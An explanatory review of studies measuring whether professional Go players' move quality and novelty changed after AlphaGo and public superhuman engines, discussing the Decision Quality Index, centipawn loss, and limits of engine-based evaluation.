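# Human decision quality and novelty in Go and chess after superhuman programs: the empirical evidence

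## What happened when machines overtook the best players of Go and chess?

Go and chess are two-player board games with no dice and no hidden information, and computer programs now play both far better than any person. In 1997, IBM's machine Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's research company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 world titles. People kept holding tournaments and recording every move, and they began to study with similar programs. Researchers have used those records to ask whether human play then became better, and whether it became more inventive or more uniform.

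### The two games

A Go board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines with 361 points where they cross. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point. Stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds enemy stones removes them from the board. The aim is to enclose more territory than the opponent. Black moves first, an advantage worth several points, so White receives compensation called komi, which is 6.5 points under Japanese and Korean rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. The half point prevents most ties. When one player is clearly stronger, the weaker one takes Black and places two or more handicap stones before the game starts. The number needed for an even contest measures the gap in strength.

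The opening is the first stage of a game, when the board is nearly empty. In Go it usually begins in the corners, where two edges help to enclose territory. Players there rely heavily on standard patterns (joseki), which are established exchanges of moves in one corner that players regard as fair to both sides. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, take the first thirty moves as the opening. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, collected Korean professional records in which games average 216 moves.

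Chess has 64 squares and sixteen pieces a side, and each kind of piece moves in its own way. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot stop. Strong players often draw. Openings have names, such as the French Defence and the Queen's Gambit, and serious players memorize many of them.

Computers took longer to overtake the best players at Go than at chess, mainly because Go has far more possible lines of play. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) estimates about 250 choices at each of 150 moves, or about 10^360 lines of play. That is more than 10^200 times the figure for chess.

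Both games use Elo ratings, which are computed from results against other rated players and measure only relative strength. By the standard formula, a player rated D points below the opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) of the available game points, which is about a quarter when D is 200. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, at 5,185 and its predecessor AlphaGo Master at 4,858. The formula predicts that Master would win about 13 of 100 games against Zero, and it won 11. Choi and colleagues put the best human players at around 3,800, older Go software below 2,000 and recent programs far above 4,000.

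### What an engine shows

An engine is a program that plays a board game and can score any position or move in it. It is superhuman when it is reliably stronger than the best human player. A Go engine helps someone study a position by listing candidate moves, with the move it rates best at the top and a win rate beside each one. It also shows a likely continuation for both sides. The win rate is the engine's estimate, as a percentage, of a player's chance of winning from that position.

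The help page of *Leela*, a free Go engine that matters a good deal in what follows, describes how to use this. The player steps through a finished game and looks for jumps in the win rate of the best move, since each jump marks a probable mistake. Suppose the preferred move has a win rate of 54% and the move actually played leaves 49%. The move cost five points. (The same subtraction underlies the Decision Quality Index, a research measure of human moves.)

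An engine's win-rate estimates depend on the games it learned from. Leela's estimates favour White in games where Black starts with handicap stones, even though the stones help Black. This happens because Leela's network learned from human games, where the player giving a handicap is stronger and wins more often.

AlphaGo also began with human games. As Dean describes it, one neural network learned to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. A copy of that network then played more than a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the moves it had chosen more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. The improved copy played itself another 30 million times, and from those games a second network learned to predict the winner from a single position. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead, using the imitating network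 to propose moves and the second network, along with fast simulated games, to score the resulting positions.

At each step, a search of this kind explores the move with the highest value of Q + U. Silver and colleagues define Q as the average score of the positions the search has found beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the network gave the move before the search and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. In the 2016 AlphaGo, P reflected human habit, while Q largely reflected the experience of self-play. A move that people almost never choose therefore starts with a tiny bonus, but the search returns to it if the few tries it gets produce a high Q.

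Move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol was such a move. Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000, and Dean traces this figure to the imitating network, so it is in effect a value of P. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo, and Lee lost the game. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

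The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unusual a move is for human players, not whether a human could find it. Google gives the same odds for move 78 of the fourth game. Lee played that move himself, and it won him his only game of the match.

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games. It started from random moves and played itself, using search to choose each move. Its network then trained to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner, and the improved network made the search stronger in the next round of games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute its strength to no longer being limited by human knowledge.

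Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, with a network of the same design trained on human games. The second network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. During training, AlphaGo Zero found several standard patterns that professionals already used, and later played previously unknown variants more often. An engine trained on human games can catch a student's mistakes, but it offers fewer alternatives to habits that all good players share.

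### When machines won, and when players could train with them

A machine's victory gives players games to study, but it doesn't give them access to the machine. In both Go and chess, victory and access came far apart, and the order in one game was the reverse of the order in the other.

| Date | What a machine did | What players could train with |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | | Chess computers in Western Europe, weaker than the best players |
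| 1989 | | Chess computers in the Soviet Union |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov | |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | Records of the games, and a scientific article |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master beats top professionals 60–0 online | Records of the games |
| February 2017 | | Leela 0.9.0, often taken as the first public Go engine of superhuman strength |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0 | Records of the games |
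| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero beats earlier versions of AlphaGo | Leela Zero, an open-source project to reproduce it |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero beats the chess engine Stockfish | Ten of the games |
| 2019 | | KataGo, an open-source Go engine |
| September 2020 | | Stockfish 12, the first release of that chess engine with a neural network |

Chess players began training with computers before computers could beat the best of them. The dates 1977 and 1989 come from work by Gaessler and Piezunka that Choi and colleagues summarise, and for years those machines were training partners of middling strength. It is also unclear whether machines had overtaken the best players by 1997. ChessBase (2017), a chess news site, doubted that Deep Blue was stronger than Garry Kasparov, whom it beat that year, though by the time of the article a good smartphone could defeat the world's number one. Because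 engines improved steadily over decades, no single month marks when chess players first had superhuman help.

AlphaZero changed how chess engines worked more than it changed the balance between people and machines. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes earlier chess programs as already superhuman, but only after extensive tuning by hand. AlphaZero started with only the rules. ChessBase reported that in 100 games against Stockfish it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but Stockfish is free to download, so its adoption of a neural network in 2020 matters for ordinary players.

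Go players had less warning than chess players. Before the 2016 match against AlphaGo, Lee and other experts expected him to win all five games. Afterwards, professionals could study AlphaGo's moves and guess at the reasons for them. They got more games to study from its online games in January 2017 and its match with Ke Jie, which Scientific American dates to May of that year, but they still could not have the program analyse positions they chose.

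Choi and colleagues date the first public engine to outperform the best human to February 2017, when, in their account, an update to Leela adopted AlphaGo's deep-reinforcement-learning algorithm. Leela's release notes give reason for some caution. Version 0.9.0, dated 18 February 2017, added a network that scores positions, and Leela's developer, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, judged the whole update to be worth one or two handicap stones. But that network had learned from human games, and the notes first mention reinforcement learning in October. Leela had also been using deep learning to choose moves since June 2016, a change Pascutto valued at six stones. The February update was probably one large step in a series, and whether Leela on a home computer could already beat the best professionals is less certain than a single date suggests.

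Shin and colleagues use a different date for access, 25 October 2017, when Leela Zero became available. Pascutto, writing as gcp in *Leela*, says he began the project after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, to replicate the result and make it publicly available. This date has a weakness too. DeepMind had announced AlphaGo Zero only a week earlier, so 25 October marks the start of the project, when the engine still had to be trained. The Korean Go association and the South Korean national team did train with Leela Zero, according to Choi and colleagues. They also quote Shin Jin-seo, who was the world's top-ranked player in 2020 and played KataGo in a 2026 match. He had used an engine since 2017 and described studying the win rate of each move as his new way of learning.

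Shin and colleagues build their research design on the gap between victory and access, which was eleven or nineteen months depending on how it is measured. From March 2016 players could see a superhuman engine's moves. From October 2017 they could also see the other moves it had considered, the win rate it gave each one and the continuation it predicted. If human moves improved at the first date, watching was enough, but if they improved only at the second, players also needed the engine's evaluations. A study that treated everything after AlphaGo as one period could not distinguish between these two explanations.

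### Why researchers use these games

Professional Go and chess games leave a complete record of the moves, with the players' names, the date and an undisputed result. In most skilled work, such as surgery or management, decisions go largely unrecorded, and years may pass before anyone knows whether they were good. Because Go records are so complete, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) could draw on more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021.

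Engines let researchers evaluate moves with a program stronger than any of the players they study, which earlier researchers on expertise could not do. An engine from 2020 can score a game from 1950 by the same standard as a game from last week, so researchers need not rely on what players of either period thought of their own moves. Scoring many games takes computing power, and Choi and colleagues spent about three months running Leela Zero over 749,190 moves from 24,973 games.

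The Go engines also came from outside the game. Professionals had not asked for them and did not believe a program could beat them. DeepMind picked Go for its complexity, and Pascutto, who according to Choi and colleagues had no interest in playing it himself, wanted to understand deep learning. These origins make it less likely that some earlier change among the players produced both the engines and the better moves, but they don't rule out the influence of other changes in the same years.

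Professional matches forbid the use of engines during play, so as long as players obey the ban, better moves reflect what the players themselves have learned. By contrast, a doctor who reads scans with the help of software may make better diagnoses without having become a better doctor. Match records do not show how players trained, however. Choi and colleagues found no data on how much each player used an engine, so researchers have to infer it from the engines' release dates and the players' ages and nationalities.

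## How is the quality of a human move measured?

Researchers compare each human move with the move an engine would have played in the same position. They don't rely on players' ratings because ratings cannot show an improvement that everyone shares. The main such measure in Go is the Decision Quality Index (DQI). Chess has an older measure, which expresses how much a move loses in hundredths of a pawn.

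### Why ratings are not enough

Before each game, the Elo formula gives a player an expected score, E, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 1/2. After the game, the player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K sets the size of the adjustment. The rating therefore rises only when the player scores higher than expected.

The Elo formula for expected score uses only the difference between the two players' ratings. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, point out that a player rated 2,400 has the same expected score against one rated 2,200 as a player rated 1,800 has against one rated 1,600. In both cases it is about 0.76. If every player became stronger or weaker by the same amount, the 2,400 player would still average 0.76 against the 2,200 player. The actual score minus the expected score (S − E) would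 still average zero, so neither rating would change on average.

In chess, an improvement shared across players can still show up in the draw rate, because stronger players draw more often. Go games almost never end in a draw, so a shared improvement may not show up at all in the results of games between people.

Engines' ratings don't solve the problem. People lose every match against the best Go engines, so, as *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* explains, an engine's rating has to come from games against other engines. Rating scales built this way can differ greatly. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used a KataGo network rated about 13,489, based on games between versions of KataGo. That rating isn't comparable with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 or with a human player's rating.

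### The Decision Quality Index

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* sets out the calculation. Researchers give KataGo the position that a professional faced just before moving. KataGo runs 10,000 simulations and picks the move it would play itself. The researchers then take KataGo's win rate for that move and its win rate for the move the professional actually played, both from the professional's side, and compute

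DQI = 100 − (win rate of the engine's move − win rate of the human move).

If the engine's move has a win rate of 54% and the human move 51%, the human move gives up three percentage points and its DQI is 97. A move that matches the engine's scores 100, as about 40% of the professional moves in the study did. The index does not depend on who is ahead, so a move that leaves a 91% win rate when 94% was available also scores 97. The study scores only the first 60 moves of each game because earlier work had found that learning from engines was concentrated there.

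The earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), used almost the same measure. Its Human-AI Gap is the same subtraction without the 100, with moves scored by Leela Zero. Korean professionals lost an average of 3.49 points per move, but the median loss was only 1.68, because a minority of large mistakes raised the mean.

Shin and colleagues chose a graded measure because it distinguishes a move that loses half a point from one that loses twenty. Counting how often people play the engine's move would be simpler, but it would treat both moves as misses.

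### Averages over an opening

Choi and colleagues measure a player's Move Quality over the first thirty moves of a game, fifteen of which are the player's. For each of those fifteen, they subtract the win rate of Leela Zero's move from the win rate of the player's move, and then they average the results. Move Quality runs from −100 to 0, and its mean in their sample was −2.01, which would be 97.99 on the DQI's scale.

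The average doesn't show how a player's losses are spread across moves. A player who loses two points on every move averages −2, as does one who matches the engine on twelve moves and loses ten points on each of three others. Choi and colleagues therefore also count the moves that lower a player's win rate by ten points or more, and record the largest drop in the game.

Shin and colleagues used Leela Zero, which *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) criticises because its win rate swings widely when the score is close and because it cannot adjust to different komi. Leela Zero assumes the Chinese komi, while Japanese and Korean games give White a point less. Much of the resulting error should cancel in the opening, since the formula subtracts two win rates that share the same wrong assumption. Late in the game a single point can decide the result, so Shin and colleagues excluded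 moves after the 150th from one of their checks. KataGo avoids this error because it can adjust to different komi.

### Centipawns in chess

Chess engines usually report an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The number combines material with factors such as king safety and piece activity, and, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) stresses, it is not a probability. *VAM* (2026) gives the usual formula for the loss on a move, which is the evaluation before the move minus the evaluation after it, both from the mover's side, with any negative result set to zero. In an example from *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), Black's move left a position 0.19 pawns worse for Black than the engine's move would have, a loss of 19 centipawns. A player's average centipawn loss for a game is the mean of the losses on their moves.

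Engines are easily strong enough to judge human moves. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* uses Stockfish 17, which has an estimated rating above 3,600. The top human player at the time was rated 2,839.

The same centipawn loss matters more in some positions than in others. Giving up 100 centipawns can turn a draw into a loss in a level position but changes nothing in an overwhelmingly won one. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) therefore converts the evaluations into win probabilities before subtracting, which produces a measure very close to the DQI. Raw centipawn loss is also misleading in nearly lost positions. *Ailed* (2026) found that centipawn losses there shrink towards zero because the evaluation can hardly fall any further, so play seems to improve as the player nears defeat.

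### Does the index measure skill?

One check comes from the case of a 13-year-old professional who used an engine in an online tournament match against a leading player in September 2020 and confessed that November. Shin and colleagues scored her first 50 moves in that match and in the 51 other matches of her career. Her moves lost an average of 1.02 points with the engine's help and 2.35 without it. The medians were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.75, so most of the difference in averages came from avoiding large mistakes.

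They also compared winners with losers, using about 990,000 moves. Winners gave up 3.43 points of win rate per move and losers 3.88. Each player makes about 75 of the first 150 moves, so the difference of 0.45 points per move adds up to about 34 points. Choi and colleagues likewise found that players who made better moves in the opening were more likely to win.

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, an essay by the Go player tuesdaybornwhale that criticizes the DQI research, reports two further checks from that research. The index clearly separates engine play from human play, and cheating experts from honest ones. Both checks are less convincing than the comparison of winners and losers. An engine is bound to score well when another engine evaluates its moves, and so is a person who copies an engine, whereas the result of a game between two people doesn't depend on an engine's evaluation.

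### Win rate is not the same as points

Win rate is a poor guide to the size of a mistake. An engine on tuesdaybornwhale's home computer gives White a 60% chance of winning from an empty board when komi is 7.5 and 44% when it is 6.5. One point of komi thus changes the win rate by 16 percentage points, so an opening move that wastes one point on the board could get a DQI of about 84. A player whose win rate has fallen to 10% can lose at most 10 percentage points, however bad the next move is.

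*Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) gives rather different figures. In its example, a one-point loss lowers the win rate by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 late in it. The two accounts are compatible if the late game is still close, because one point then decides the result, whereas it makes no difference in a game that is practically over. The early figure may also be lower because of the engine, since win rates tend to become more extreme as engines get stronger.

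One example is a handicap game in which Black's lead shrinks move by move while Black's win rate stays above 90%. When the lead disappears, the win rate collapses. Anyone looking only at win rates would blame the last small mistake, even though it was no worse than the ones before it.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen propose measuring the effect of a move in points instead: the expected final margin after the move minus the expected margin before it. KataGo estimates these margins, and strong players already think in points. However, a person who plays safely when ahead would look careless on a points scale. Most engines play this way too, because they choose moves by win rate and will give up points for safety once it reaches about 98%. Chess analysts start with a unit much like points and convert it into win probability, while critics of the Go research want to move from win rate to points. I doubt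 either unit suits every purpose, since points measure how much a move lost but not how much that loss changed the chance of winning, which is what win rate measures.

This problem matters less for studies of change over time, because they mostly compare openings with openings. Even tuesdaybornwhale accepts that an 8-point mistake means much the same thing in two games at the same stage. Comparisons between stages are less reliable. Shin and colleagues found the largest losses between each player's 31st and 60th moves, and they think this is because good moves become harder to find as the stones begin to interact. The critic thinks it is because games are still close at that stage, which makes small mistakes look large. Even within one stage, the DQI could rise without anyone playing better if games became lopsided earlier than they used to.

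### The engine as judge

KataGo and Leela Zero are both based on the methods of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and professionals train with both. Someone who has memorized the openings KataGo rates highest will score 100 on those moves whether or not they are the best. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that by an "optimal" decision they mean the best the engine can find, not the true best move.

For most positions nobody can tell whether the engine is wrong, but exact solvers can check its moves on small boards and in some specially constructed endgames. Husna and Müller tested KataGo on 22 hard endgame puzzles that can be solved exactly. With a strong network and a short search, it found a correct move 73.6% of the time, compared with 98.3% and 99.7% on two larger, easier sets. Longer searches did not reliably help, and in one puzzle KataGo ended up spending almost all its search on a losing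 move. The puzzles are artificial endgames decided by half a point, whereas the DQI covers only the first 60 moves of real games, so these results do not show that KataGo makes many mistakes in the opening.

Some evidence suggests that agreement with an engine reflects more than imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) cites research on 300 years of Go games in which human moves increasingly matched those of an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero, even though players had no engine to copy for nearly all of that time. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such an engine became public, and learning is much harder to separate from copying after that point.

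*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* tests whether copying explains the improvement in human moves by looking only at the roughly 60% of moves that differ from KataGo's choice. The quality of these moves also rose, which exact copying of the top move can't explain. But KataGo also scored these moves, so the test does not show that a different evaluator would find the same improvement.

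The missing test is to rescore the games with a superhuman engine that works on different principles. Go has no obvious candidate, since the older kind of program was far weaker than professionals. Chess has better candidates in Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, two strong engines with very different networks. Husna and Müller describe earlier work that compared both engines against databases of perfectly solved endgames.

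Another way to measure quality is to have people play an engine of fixed strength and count the handicap stones they need. Comparing the best professionals of 2015 and 2026 this way would measure progress without relying on the engine's evaluation of their moves. Lantz reports in *go lives* that Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in 2026. KataGo did not exist in 2015, so there is no result from that year to compare with his.

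### Moves that only an engine can follow up

Engine evaluations assume that both sides will continue to play like the engine. *Game Intelligence* (2023) describes this as a common limitation of existing measures, since they don't account for how humans play. A move may deserve its high win rate only if the player then finds several difficult follow-ups. A move that sets a trap will score badly if an engine would avoid the trap, even if most human opponents would fall for it.

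*Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) tried to measure how hard the engine's recommended lines are to follow. At each of eight half-moves (four moves by each side), it takes the gap between the best and second-best move and treats a small gap as a hard choice. The difficulties are added up to give a total in bits, where 4 bits corresponds to 16 equally likely paths. In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, the total for beginners stayed between 6 and 7 bits. For experts it was often below 4, though level positions were hard for them too.

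Barthelemy represented these beginners and experts with settings in a model and did not observe real people choosing moves. The model probably also overstates the problem, because choosing the worse of two moves does very little harm when they are close in value.

Results of games between people are better evidence. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) identifies chess positions that engines rate as equal but in which one side reproducibly does better in human games. *Hallucinations on the Board* leaves out moves that lose between 10 and 20 points of win probability, because expert human annotators routinely disagree with the engine about them, often for sound practical reasons.

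The average losses in the Go studies are only 2 to 4 points a move. A loss that small is weak evidence about any single decision, but an average over many thousands of moves can still show a change in skill, provided that players depart from the engine's choice for practical reasons about as often in one period as in another.

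## Did professional Go players make better decisions after AlphaGo?

Professional Go players made better opening moves after superhuman engines appeared. Three studies found this, using two different engines and three collections of games, and two of them estimated the improvement at 0.6 and 0.76 points of win rate per move. The evidence for later moves is much weaker, so it is less clear how much stronger players have become over a whole game.

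### The first measurement

Shin and colleagues published the first measurement in 2021. They used Leela Zero to score 1,357,523 moves from games between Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. They split the games into three periods, at the AlphaGo match and at the release of Leela Zero nineteen months later. For each period, they calculated the average loss over each player's first ten moves, the next ten, and so on up to the 140th.

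The losses hardly changed after the AlphaGo match. After Leela Zero's release, they fell clearly in each player's first 50 moves, but from the 51st move on the averages stayed about the same as before AlphaGo. The paper shows these results in a chart and gives no single figure for the size of the drop.

Averages like these could improve just because weaker players played fewer games. Shin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with fixed effects, a statistical method that here compares each player with the same player in other months. Among players who had access to engines, losses were still significantly smaller in most months after Leela Zero's release, but in most earlier months they were not.

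### Seventy-one years of openings

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* covers a much longer period, using 5,857,513 moves from the first 60 of each game played between 1950 and 2021. The analysis uses fixed effects for players, which compare players only with themselves, so a stronger generation replacing a weaker one does not count as an improvement. It also uses fixed effects for move numbers, so that tenth moves, for example, are compared with other tenth moves.

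The trend is nearly flat from 1950 to 2016, which the researchers had not expected, and then rises sharply. After superhuman engines arrived, the DQI of an ordinary move was 0.598 points higher, with a standard error of 0.016. The DQI of a game's first new move, the one that makes its sequence differ from every earlier game, rose more, by about 1.11 points. Each game has only one such move, so the average increase over all 60 moves is still about 0.6.

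The line could be flat even if professional Go improved over the 66 years. If each generation played better than the last, but individual players stayed at about the same level throughout their careers, the player fixed effects would absorb all of the progress. A decline with age could also cancel out what players learned. The professional population did change. In *PGD*, a collection of 98,043 professional games, most players before 1990 were between 30 and 50 years old, while players in their twenties have dominated this century (Gao, 2022).

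Slow progress from one generation to the next would also fit the 300-year rise in agreement with engine moves that Brinkmann and colleagues cite. The flat line shows that individual professionals rarely got better at openings from one year to the next before 2016, but they did after that.

### A closer look at 2015 to 2019

Choi and colleagues studied a shorter period in more detail. They analyzed 749,190 moves, the first thirty from each major game that 1,241 professionals played from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's update of February 2017, players lost an average of 2.47 points per move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less, a drop of 30.5%. Fixed effects for player and opponent rule out a change in who was playing as the cause.

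That figure is an average over almost three years, during which the improvement kept growing. When Choi and colleagues allowed for trends, they found that players improved by 0.007 points a quarter before the update and by about 0.12 points a quarter after it. In their model, the gain was only 0.22 points in the first full quarter after the update. The largest gain was about 1.3 points, nearly half the original gap.

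Serious mistakes also became rarer. The number of errors of ten points or more fell by 33.7%, from about one in every six openings to one in every nine. The largest drop in a player's win rate shrank by 21.9%, from about 6.5 points to 5.1.

Choi and colleagues conclude that players improved mainly by making fewer and smaller mistakes of this kind, but by their own figures, most of the gain must have come from slightly better choices on many ordinary moves. A gain of 0.756 points per move adds up to about 11 points over fifteen moves. The reduction in the largest drop accounts for only 1.4 of those points. Avoiding one ten-point error in every eighteen openings saves about half a point per opening, and some of that saving is already included in the 1.4 points.

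### How much is 0.6 points worth?

A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move adds up to 18 points of win rate. A professional who has improved this much would leave the opening with a win rate of about 68% instead of 50%, by KataGo's estimate, against an otherwise equal opponent who still plays the openings of 2015.

The 68% figure applies only if both sides go on to play like engines. People make more mistakes, so an early lead is worth less to them. Gao's figures on komi show roughly how much less. KataGo gives Black a 64% chance of winning when komi is 4.5 and 39% when it is 7.5, so one point on the board is worth about 8 percentage points. In the professional games that Gao collected, Black won 55.5% of the time when komi was 4.5 and 46.9% when it was 7.5, a difference of about 3 percentage points per point on the board. A gain of 18 percentage points in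 KataGo's estimate is therefore worth a little over two points on the board, or about 6 percentage points in a game between professionals.

The data from Choi and colleagues suggest an even smaller effect. Players whose opening moves were on average one point better than usual, or 15 points better over the fifteen moves, won about 2.6 percentage points more often. At this rate, an 18-point improvement would raise the win rate by about 3 percentage points. Both estimates are rough, because games with different komi come from different periods and Choi and colleagues used a different engine. Together they suggest that the improved player would win about 53 to 56 of 100 games against the opponent from 2015. By the Elo formula, that is a rating difference of 20 to 40 points.

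The gain in opening quality is very large, however, compared with the differences between professionals. In the same data, a player ranked 1,000 places higher in the world gives up only about 0.85 points less per opening move, so the gain of 0.756 points is about the size of the gap between two players 900 places apart. The gain looks so big on this scale partly because strong and weak professionals play openings of similar quality. Most of the best players' advantage must come later in the game.

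### Did engines cause the improvement?

Each study mainly compares play before and after engines arrived. Engines reached nearly all professionals at about the same time, so any other change in professional Go around 2016 and 2017 would look like an effect of engines. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean control group. The 2023 paper says only that engines "may have" led players to explore new moves and so to decide better. The closest thing to a control group is the Korean players who had little access to engines during military service, and their moves did not clearly improve.

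The most obvious alternative explanation is a change in who plays, and player fixed effects control for most of it. They compare each player's games with that player's own earlier games, so players who turned professional in 2018 can't produce the rise by being better than the people they replaced. Fixed effects don't remove the effects of ageing, and a player followed from 17 to 21 would probably have improved anyway. But the players in Choi and colleagues' sample were also getting older in 2015 and 2016, when they improved by only 0.007 points a quarter. Ageing can hardly explain a rate about seventeen times as high just after a new training tool came out.

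Time limits are harder to rule out, because the main regressions do not control for them. Players with less time to think should play worse, so a shift towards faster games would have hidden some of the improvement, while a shift towards slower games could have produced some of it. Repeating the analysis within tournaments whose time limits stayed the same would test this directly.

The pandemic moved many matches online, where players could consult an engine without anyone noticing. Shin and colleagues explain that the match in which the 13-year-old professional cheated was online because of a lockdown. Undetected cheating would raise the DQI without any improvement in skill, so it could have inflated the averages for 2020 and 2021 in the long study. It can't explain the rise before 2020, because Choi and colleagues' games end in 2019, those in the first Korean study end in March 2020, and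 both sets show the improvement.

Differences in komi matter very little. Choi and colleagues include komi in their comparison of younger and older players, and games with a komi of 7.5 differ from other games by less than 0.04 points per move.

Professional play was already changing before AlphaGo. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio et al., 2026) measures "tension", which is how much the fates of different groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another. When tension is high, one move can affect several parts of the board at once. In professional games with long time limits, tension was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019. The rise started soon after the first big advances in Go programs such as Crazy Stone, though these programs were still far weaker than professionals.

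Tension measures how complicated the board is, and a complicated position can result from good or bad moves. These results therefore do not show that decisions were improving from 2008, but they do show that professional Go was already changing when AlphaGo arrived. Comparing the years before and after 2016 may thus lead to attributing changes to engines that had other causes.

Engines are still by far the best explanation for the better openings. Individual players had shown almost no improvement for decades, then improved within months of getting a program they could use to find their mistakes. The gain also grew quarter by quarter, as it would if players were learning, whereas a change in the rules or the tournament schedule would more likely cause a single jump. The size of the effect is less certain, because the 0.6 points are the difference between two periods, and part of that difference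 may have nothing to do with engines.

### Are players stronger over a whole game?

The competitive player tuesdaybornwhale accepts that the DQI went up but doubts that this made anyone a better player. The first 60 moves almost never decide a game between strong players and rarely give either side a meaningful advantage. A game that goes to the end lasts around 240 moves, and most of the opening is standard patterns that players know by heart. In a typical tournament game, tuesdaybornwhale expects to make only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and those matter less on average than the later ones. On this view, professionals have memorized the openings the engine rates highly but have not improved at the later moves that decide games.

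The estimates above partly support this objection. If an 18-point gain in the opening is worth only 3 to 6 percentage points in a game between people, most of the result does depend on later play. But the small advantage still matters, because two points on the board are enough to decide a close game, and a professional who gave them away in every opening would soon notice.

In the earlier Korean study, Shin and colleagues counted each player's moves separately and found improvement in the first 50, which takes the game to about move 100. By then, fighting between groups of stones has usually begun, and much of the play no longer follows standard patterns. The 2023 study stops at move 60 because of the Korean result, and tuesdaybornwhale mistakes that cutoff for the point where improvement ends.

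The long study suggests an earlier limit. It divides the first 60 moves on the board into blocks of ten and reports a gain in every block except the last, moves 51 to 60. The two studies used different engines and players, so we can't set a precise limit, but the gain probably fades somewhere between moves 50 and 100. Even if it lasts until move 100, more than half of an average 216-move game shows no visible improvement.

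Choi and colleagues also analyzed later moves, but only by comparing younger players with older ones. Younger players improved by 0.203 points per move more than older players over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 points more over the first 180. The second figure is lower mostly because it averages the gain from the first 30 moves over 180. If younger players had gained nothing extra after move 30, it would be 0.034. The remainder implies an extra gain of about 0.02 points per move between moves 31 and 180, about a tenth of the figure for the first 30.

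That is weak evidence that learning continued past the opening, and it could easily be noise. It also can't show how much professionals improved overall in the middle of the game. If younger and older players had both become much better there by the same amount, the difference between their improvements would be zero. The simple averages for all players, which don't depend on this comparison, also show the improvement shrinking as later moves are included.

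KataGo scored every move of the complete games in Gao's collection. The average loss per move fell after AlphaGo, both in win rate and in points on the board. The fall in points shows that the improvement isn't just a quirk of the win-rate scale. But better openings alone could lower a whole-game average. If moves improved by 0.6 points in the first 60 of 216 moves and not at all afterwards, the average would still fall by about 0.17 points. The average point loss over moves 100 to 200 would be a better test of whether later play improved.

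In the same games, professionals chose the engine's preferred move more often after 2016. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)*, an extended version of Gao's collection with 98,525 games, shows this agreement rising strongly in the first 50 moves and much more slowly in later moves. The slower rise is some evidence that later play also changed, but not strong evidence that it improved, because a player can match the engine more often and still lose just as much on the moves that don't match.

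Choi and colleagues argue that learning is much harder after the opening because engines help most when uncertainty is greatest. They think this is at the start, when the board is almost empty and a player has the most moves to choose from. As the board fills up, they suggest, moves become easier to judge. This doesn't fit well with the Korean results, in which players lost the most per move between their own 31st and 60th moves. By that measure, the middle of the game had the most room for improvement, yet players improved little or not at all in much of it.

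Shin and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation. Openings resemble one another, so what a player learns about them from an engine may well be useful in later games. Middle-game positions are more complicated and rarely repeat. Professionals may have tried to learn the middle game from engines, made little progress and gone back to working on their openings.

The best reply to tuesdaybornwhale is that the studies may be poor at detecting improvement later in the game. A mistake lowers a player's win rate more when the game is close. If professionals now make fewer mistakes in the opening, more games should still be close at move 100, so a mistake that loses the same number of points would lower the win rate more than it used to. Players could therefore lose fewer points to mistakes than before while the average loss in win rate stayed the same.

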